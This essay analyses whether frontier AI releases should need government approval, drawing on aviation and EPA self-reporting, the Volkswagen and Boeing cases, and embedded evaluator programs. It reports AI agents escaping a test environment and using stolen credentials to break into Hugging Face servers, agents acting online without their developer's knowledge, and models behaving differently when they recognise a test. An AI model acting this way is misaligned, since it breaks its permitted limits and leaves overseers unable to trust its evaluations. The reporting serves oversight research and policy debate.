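The reporters in the aviation examples are mostly individuals, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to get candor from companies. Under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can have the punitive part of its fine cut by 75%. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit or a similar program, the EPA can waive that part entirely. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations found through monitoring that the law already required.

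*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and was more likely to concern paperwork, such as a missing report on stored chemicals, than actual pollution. Companies may have hidden their larger violations, but the comparison can't show how much they hid, because the policy excluded the most harmful violations and companies may commit more small violations than large ones.

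In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) compared industrial sites that had reported their own violations with similar sites that had not, before and after the disclosure. The sites that reported violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance, and regulators shifted inspections away from them. The researchers could not assign disclosure at random. A site whose managers had already decided to clean up might have both reported violations and improved, even if the policy had no effect on it.

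Their earlier paper, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), is more directly relevant to getting candor. It found that sites were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency thus worked alongside the threat of discovery. Pilots face a similar choice, since radar or a controller may reveal a violation they don't report.

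These studies suggest that a company will volunteer information to an agency that can fine it, but they provide little evidence about the information an AI tester most wants. The nearest equivalent to the water-plant attack would be a serious hazard that only the company knows about and that could keep a profitable product off the market. The EPA's discount reduces a fine, which is usually small compared with the cost of losing a launch.

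### Volkswagen and Boeing

Manufacturers have deceived authorities that could keep a product off the market. A new car model can't go on sale in the United States without an EPA certificate that it meets pollution limits. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognized the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

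Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in a 2014 study that measured emissions on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the company admitted the truth only when the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The approval requirement therefore gave Volkswagen a reason to cheat, but regulators later used it to make the company confess.

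Volkswagen would not have had its main reason to cheat if emissions testing had been purely advisory, with no legal limit. But a limit that regulators enforced only after sale, through fines and recalls, would have given it much the same reason. Companies also manipulate tests that have no legal force. In 2013 reviewers found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone ran its processor faster when it recognized certain performance tests. The higher scores served only to impress buyers. An AI developer that wanted a good public safety score could do something similar under advisory testing, though it would have a stronger reason to if regulators could veto a release.

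Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor gave a false reading. The FAA had certified the aircraft, relying on Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf for much of the work. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure.

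In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. They concealed that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed. The group then left MCAS out of its report, and pilot manuals did not mention it. Boeing wanted to avoid a requirement for expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA imposed one. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

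The design error would probably have occurred under advisory testing too. Boeing's engineers relied on one sensor and expected pilots to recognize and correct a malfunction within seconds, and both decisions reflected poor judgment about safety more than fear of the FAA. It is less clear whether Boeing would still have concealed information. It did so to influence a binding decision about training, and without one it would have had less reason to hide anything from the FAA. But it would still have wanted to tell airlines that their pilots needed no simulator time. Advisory testing would also have left Boeing free to ignore an FAA expert who did spot the problem.

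### What carries over to AI

The reporting systems that worked best protected individuals who had made honest mistakes, while a release decision affects a company with a product to sell. Pilots who describe a missed altitude don't put their airline's next aircraft at risk. An AI engineer who describes the water-plant attack might delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for a year, and may fear the employer more than the government, as the pilots at Delta did. For the company itself, certification is the closer comparison, and certification has a worse record.

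Anonymity would also be much harder to provide for AI workers. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, and it replaces airport names in its database with "ZZZ". Aviation groups agreed to support the system only after it removed references to particular airlines and aircraft models. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and a useful report on an unreleased model would describe abilities that might identify its developer, or even the team. Protecting AI workers would therefore have to depend mainly on limiting what recipients may do with their reports, as in Denmark.

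Having few firms could help, because AI developers are hostages of each other in Rees's sense. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But leading AI companies also compete for the same customers and staff, and a rival's engineer who inspected an unreleased model would learn commercial secrets along with its flaws. Owners of nuclear plants in the 1980s could show one another their weaknesses without losing customers, because they mostly sold electricity in separate territories.

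AI products also change too fast for some of these methods. Bond complained in 1979 that much of NASA's data was nearly a year old. Such a delay matters more for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months, than for aircraft, which fly for decades. INPO's 17-month cycle would miss whole generations of models. Short reporting deadlines, such as Denmark's 72 hours, would transfer to AI more easily, as would lessons about weaknesses that recur across models, such as ways around a common type of safeguard.

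The longest-running systems also had accidents to learn from. After an aircraft crashes, investigators can find out whether anyone had already noticed the hazard and whether the warning reached the right people, as they did after the TWA crash. Frontier AI has no comparable record of disasters, so regulators have little to check developers' reports against.

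## Do AI developers and evaluators speak less freely when more is at stake?

No experiment has compared what an AI developer tells testers when it alone decides on release with what it tells them when an authority could block the release. A good experiment would take two similar models from one company, test one under each rule, and count how many of the known flaws the testers were told about. Only insiders could make that count. The direct evidence from AI comes from cases where bad news could hurt a company's sales or reputation, or an employee's career. None of these cases involved a legal power to refuse a launch.

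### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns these votes into a score for each model. No regulator uses the scores, but they influence the press and the industry, so developers have a commercial reason to want high ones.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The researchers analyzed about two million head-to-head comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, and collected a sample in early 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under disguised names. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The researchers found no private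 tests by academic labs, which may not have known that the site allowed them.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margin of error for the identical copies was about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% range, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

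The study also measured the benefit of preparing for the test. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

This is good evidence that AI companies will select favorable results when a score is valuable and the rules allow it, like the developer in the earlier example that runs an evaluation ten times and submits only the pass. But Cohere competes with the companies the study criticizes, and the votes measure whether users like an answer, not whether a model is dangerous. A company that hides a mediocre popularity score might still report a serious hazard. The companies also selected their scores without any threat of a veto, so keeping testing advisory would not remove the temptation to do this.

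Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and allow no withdrawals. An approving authority could apply the same rule to its own tests, but would have trouble enforcing it for tests that developers run on their own computers.

### Why testers need the developer's own records

Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research gives this as one reason outsiders should not examine only the finished model. It adds that some of the worst dangers may arise while a developer uses a model internally, and that much depends on how well the developer monitors it.

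Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A tester also needs to know what the model did during training, which alarms it set off and how staff responded. The developer holds the records of all this, and an outsider may not know that a particular record exists.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Neither company gave the evaluators any power over releases.

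On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started work on these terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

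OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Two of the four, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, have described their terms in detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

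| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator may say about those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
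| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will publish some of its findings but report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can use the findings to make models safer.

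Transluce says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may speak more freely because a stray remark won't appear in a public report, much as nuclear workers spoke to the industry's own inspectors. But if an engineer mentions that an attack on a model usually succeeds on the third try, and Apollo can't reproduce the attack, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo may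 at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Higher stakes do not always make developers more secretive. Both companies gave outsiders more access while public concern about their AI agents was growing. But in these cases, an unfavorable report would embarrass the company without stopping it from selling a model.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic began before the October announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October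 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible for evidence about how a company does its research so quickly. The redactions also show that narrow categories can still cover most of what matters in a particular report.

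The same work showed that Anthropic was franker with METR in confidence than with the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out Anthropic's uncertainty. This difference in frankness supports the argument for keeping some test results private.

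METR then disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been blunter, writing that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey that Anthropic cited to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later, so the blunt criticism did not end METR's role as an evaluator.

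### When evaluators hold back

METR has also described how its dependence on developers affects what it publishes. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models.

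According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let any participating company withdraw without the public finding out, as long as the company had not yet approved the release of its confidential information. METR contested relatively few redactions because it wanted to preserve its working relationships. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

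METR's admission is some of the best evidence on the subject because it reflected poorly on METR's own process. It also complicates the usual argument about approval, since METR could not block anything yet held back because the companies could stop cooperating. A legal right of access would make METR less dependent on their cooperation, with or without a veto. But the option to leave quietly may have helped persuade four competitors to take part, and there is no way to know how many would have joined without it.

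Gyges (2026) asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no, noting that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR itself discloses the social ties. It says it relies on donations and had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, though it does need them for access. Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but the published disagreements show that METR can still contradict the company while working in its offices.

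### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees may have more to fear from speaking candidly than their company or its evaluators do. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details.

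The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

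They also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to the letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). This is weak evidence that candor fell, because it comes from one side of a dispute and nobody has published a survey or a count of contacts with evaluators. OpenAI's formal cooperation with METR continued. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

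Even so, the dispute could discourage informal contact whichever account is true. If OpenAI is right, the researchers broke rules it considers clear, but colleagues who have heard only a general description may not know what is forbidden. If the researchers are right, they lost their jobs for doing their work. Either way, the safest course for a colleague is to say nothing to an evaluator without written permission, which would slow the informal contact that good testing depends on. An Anthropic employee, for example, started a similar exercise in which METR attacked the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

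OpenAI dismissed the researchers under a largely voluntary system of testing. The fear here was of the employer, as it was for the Delta pilots who stopped reporting. Mandatory release approval would not remove that fear, and could increase it by making a careless remark more harmful to the company.

### Incidents that developers disclosed

Developers sometimes publicize their own serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

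The disclosure was valuable because ordinary pre-release testing would not have caught the problem. Apollo Research points out that it arose much earlier in development. But the disclosure is only moderate evidence of voluntary candor, because the agents had broken into another company's servers and OpenAI could not count on keeping the incident secret. A better test would be whether a developer discloses a failure that only it knows about, but outsiders would not hear of such a failure if the developer kept quiet.

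Developers also can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed. According to Сизов, new cases of agents acting outside their instructions emerged every week or two from late August. In at least two of them, OpenAI's agents had acted on the open internet without the company's knowledge.

In August the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the theft gives developers reason to be cautious about what they share with evaluators.

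California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to disclose evidence about risk and gives officials ways to check it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, write that the state still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without a reliable count of incidents, a rise in reports could mean either that developers have become more open or that their models are causing more incidents.

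### Sharing after the Fable 5 suspension

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the government's forced suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. Developers might have shared less afterwards if they had concluded that cooperation was dangerous. There is no clear sign that they shared less, though nobody appears to have studied the question systematically.

Most of the visible changes were toward more sharing. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* reports that Anthropic promised the government expanded early access and drafted a common method for rating jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Developers also kept giving private evaluators early access. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the suspension and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic declined to submit models to UK AISI, but the White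 House was pressing developers to withhold models from Britain at around the same time.

Anthropic made its promise to the government under pressure, so the promise is poor evidence of greater willingness to share. Access is also the easiest part of candor for outsiders to see. The number of flaws that developers reported to CAISI before and after June would be much more informative, but neither side has published it.

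## What is the case for requiring approval before release?

Supporters of an approval rule have to show why the developer should not make the final decision on release, even if developers would keep sharing bad results under the rule. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a frontier model that fails a mandatory review should stay off the market. Sexton and others give several reasons, some of which are better arguments for mandatory testing than for a veto over release.

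### Developers bear only part of the harm

A developer keeps the profit from an early launch, while other people bear most of the damage if the model helps someone attack a hospital. Developers also compete with one another, so each loses customers if it waits. A company that follows its own interests will therefore launch some models when holding them back would be better for society.

Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. The developer would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If delaying the launch to fix the flaw would cost the developer $300 million because rivals would take its customers, it launches with the flaw. If a common rule held rivals back too, waiting might cost only $50 million, and the developer would rather fix the flaw.

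Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing capabilities ahead of anyone's understanding of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments over the past two years, though it doesn't list the commitments.

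The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that companies are so reckless. In a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants an FDA for AI, Ball said he didn't think any leading lab would release a model that seemed able to help overthrow the US government (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate*). Developers have held models back before. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI shelved its latest model in autumn 2026 over doubts that it would respect users' instructions and limits, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

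Ball's reply is more convincing for obvious catastrophes, which would also ruin the developer, than for a 1% risk that a company might accept but other people would not. Penalties after the fact could make companies less willing to take such risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in an article reprinted by the advocacy group Encode, describes such penalties as the traditional American approach to computing. But they deter less when the harm could exceed the company's worth, because a court can't collect $100 billion from a company worth $10 billion.

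### A developer can walk away

Testing protects the public only if testers see the dangerous models, and a developer has the most reason to refuse testing when it expects a bad result. Sexton objects that a voluntary system lets AI companies leave at any time, which Americans would not tolerate in other dangerous industries. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, although its policy page says it already submits its systems to both government institutes.

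This is a good argument for making testing compulsory, but a law can require testing and still leave the release decision to the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a law. Once it had the staff and equipment, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

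The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, replied that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test their models. If CAISI is understaffed, a developer could avoid testing by waiting for the deadline to pass. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, and ABC News later reported $10 million, so this is a real risk. More funding would reduce the risk without a veto over releases, but a rule that delayed release until testing was finished would eliminate it.

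Developers can also avoid an approval rule by using an unapproved model only internally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said checks tied to a launch would probably be rushed, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Companies could refuse these assessments unless assessors had a legal right of entry, but her plan wouldn't require approval before release.

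### Some releases cannot be undone

Someone should check a model before release because a developer that publishes dangerous weights can't get them back, and a fine won't delete the copies. A wrongful refusal is easier to correct, since the authority can reverse its decision the next month.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) calls for regulation of four risks, chosen partly because the harm would be hard to reverse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, the company wants compulsory testing before release for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but denies wanting to ban open weights.

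The argument is weaker for hosted models, which can be shut down. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order, although users keep any instructions they have already copied. The main difficulty with open weights is that an American authority can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing them in China. Hassabis would apply his rules to models from any country and keep those that fail out of the American market, but a criminal could still download them elsewhere.

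In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, warns against letting safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name". He says that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. He also expects open models to come closer to today's frontier, in which case the argument for approval would apply to more of them. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to require approval specifically when a developer within the law's reach wants to publish the weights of a highly capable model.

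### Washington already intervenes without published rules

The Fable 5 shutdown showed that officials can remove a model from the market without a licensing law. Supporters of approval conclude that the government will intervene anyway, so Congress should require it to follow published standards that apply to every developer.

Sexton asks whether officials would have acted the same way over a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5. His source compares the two models' programming ability, so it doesn't show that they were equally dangerous. But the complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on that comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic went through different processes within weeks of each other, and that neither process had a published standard.

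Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Nolan that the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan. Smith thought the government had been right to act on an urgent risk but had only an export-control tool to use. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, also asked for a consistent, repeatable approach to federal testing.

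However, Congress could write clear rules without requiring approval. It could define when officials may suspend a model, make them publish their reasons and give the developer a quick appeal. An approval law could also give officials a new way to favor some developers over others, and Sexton concedes that future administrations might use it for purposes other than safety. His criteria wouldn't take away the export-control power that officials already have.

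Anthropic's framework has several protections against such abuse. The agency might have to sue before it could impose a remedy, and it could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. These limits address much of the concern about favoritism, but they would also slow the agency when its objections to a model were justified.

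### Other dangerous products need approval first

Supporters also argue that frontier models may now belong among the products that the United States checks before sale because a bad design could kill many people. Sexton's examples of such products are cars, medicines and nuclear technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration.

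Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to think it was too early to require approval. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Anthropic asked only for transparency, to avoid rules that might miss the real dangers. He thinks the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview have now made the form of the risks clear, and that biological risks may soon follow.

On October 6, 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for drug-style approval of AI on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). According to 凤凰网, Hinton said that a company can't simply invent a drug and sell it. It must first convince the FDA, which costs about a billion dollars, and he said AI should face at least that requirement. He guessed that only a year or two remained before the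 situation became much worse.

In 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton describes a recent closed briefing for US senators where he heard and liked the idea of making developers prove their models are safe before launch. He left slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who came were already concerned about AI.

Moving the burden of proof to the developer can increase the amount of testing. Suppose 20 simulated attacks on a water plant all fail. If officials have to prove danger, these tests give them no evidence for blocking the release. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 runs without a success (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The rule would require the testing that revealed the flaw in the imaginary company's model.

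Not all the industries cited as precedents need safety approval before release. American carmakers need the government's advance approval on emissions, but they certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards. Cars are therefore a better argument for binding standards than for mandatory safety approval. Medicines and reactors are closer parallels, but a general-purpose model has far more uses than either. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warns in the article Encode reprinted that approval would create "a false sense of security", because a laboratory can study only part of what such a model will do.

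### Third Way's eight criteria

Sexton tries to meet several of these objections with eight criteria for a review system.

| Criterion | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Cover every developer releasing frontier models in the United States, with the frontier defined by training volume and capability |
| Comprehensive | Have independent evaluators answer whether a model is safe to release before it launches |
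| Continuous and iterative | Evaluate safety throughout development and after release |
| Tiered | Give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first |
| Flexible | Put time limits on decisions and make them reversible where possible |
| Transparent | Publish as much of the evaluation as practicable |
| Pro-competitive | Keep the burden low enough that responsible competitors can enter |
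| Classified and unclassified | Consult intelligence and security agencies that hold relevant secrets |

Some of the criteria conflict. The public can't check a refusal that rests on classified evidence, and a decision to allow open weights can't be reversed. The memo also doesn't specify how much risk makes a model unsafe, although a published threshold would do more than anything else on the list to prevent arbitrary decisions.

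Sexton considers two ways to run the system. CAISI could decide directly, with clear authority and easier access to secrets, but it might work slowly and would be open to White House interference. Independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by the government, might be better protected from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them. He notes that neither of the two congressional proposals built around such auditors requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. Under either plan, he wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year.

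### Which developers support a veto?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals from the heads of the leading AI developers and found that they share a focus on the few most powerful models but differ over whether government should have the final say.

| Company | Compulsory testing before release? | Power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by a qualified third party | Yes, within limits |
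| Google DeepMind | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Yes, once the tests have proved reliable |
| OpenAI | Yes, by CAISI | Not in its June blueprint |
| Microsoft | Smith says models need assessment before release | No clear current position |

Nothing in Anthropic's full framework makes every launch wait for an official's consent, although Axios describes the proposal as a federal power to block releases from the first day. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's own summary, asks for authority beyond current law and the bills then in Congress, but adds that governments could begin with a lighter approach. Under the framework, an agency would review published reports and outside evaluations, then act if documents were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the company, bar it from deploying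 further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. It would begin with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release. Once its methods worked, frontier models would have to pass its review before entering the American market. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

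In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to fund testing without requiring approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. By September, OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements and common standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane didn't say that a government agency should enforce those standards with a veto, and he still pointed to the June blueprint, which rules out a veto.

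Microsoft has become less specific about regulation. Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft Calls for a New U.S. Agency to Regulate AI* (2023) reported that in May 2023 the company called for a new agency and for licenses to operate the most powerful AI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) supports joint testing with governments but doesn't mention approval. Peers's *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Hassabis's idea "important". That doesn't mean he endorses every part of it.

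Support from companies that would face the rules is weak evidence that the rules are good. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework would spare small firms, since it covers only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But a fast-growing challenger would take on the full burden as it began to compete with the leaders.

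### Can compulsion replace goodwill?

Supporters argue that the law can require developers to disclose their test results, and can punish those who hide bad ones from an authority that could block release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let developers deploy models only if they take part in a federal evaluation program, with steep daily fines for violators, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

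Anthropic's framework has more detail on how to get candid information. Outside evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required tests and disclosures. Fines would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. Employees could report concerns anonymously inside the company, which could not retaliate against them or use contracts to stop them from going to officials.

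The exact duty determines whether this would reveal the water-plant result. A company that ran an optional test and kept quiet might not have made a false statement. But Anthropic would also require developers to file a risk report at least every six months, giving a representative picture of what they know about their models' dangerous abilities. Such a duty could reveal the result, provided the engineers had to keep records and the report was due before launch.

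Penalties also need a realistic chance of detection. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of discovery, the fine had to exceed $500 million to outweigh a delay that cost $50 million. Protecting whistleblowers could make a much smaller fine sufficient. If each of the five employees who know about the attack had an independent 20% chance of telling officials, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 67% (1 − 0.8^5), and a fine of $75 million would be enough. In practice their choices wouldn't be independent, since colleagues watch what happens to anyone who speaks. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals could make all five more cautious, and a company could respond by telling fewer people.

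The evaluators would also need enough skill to ask about attacks the company had not mentioned, and the larger CAISI budget that Sexton wants could help pay for that skill. Whether people were curious and shared their hunches would still depend on goodwill.

Anthropic intends its proposed rules on false statements, fines and whistleblowers to apply under any system of enforcement, so Congress could adopt them without requiring approval before release. The same fine would then deter more concealment, because a company could report a flaw and still launch on time.

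## What is the case against requiring approval before release?

Most people who oppose release approval do not oppose testing. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Castro asks Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models and notes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) also favors CAISI's voluntary tests. Both object to giving officials the power to refuse a release, but some of their arguments would apply to any compulsory test.

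### Collaborator or adversary?

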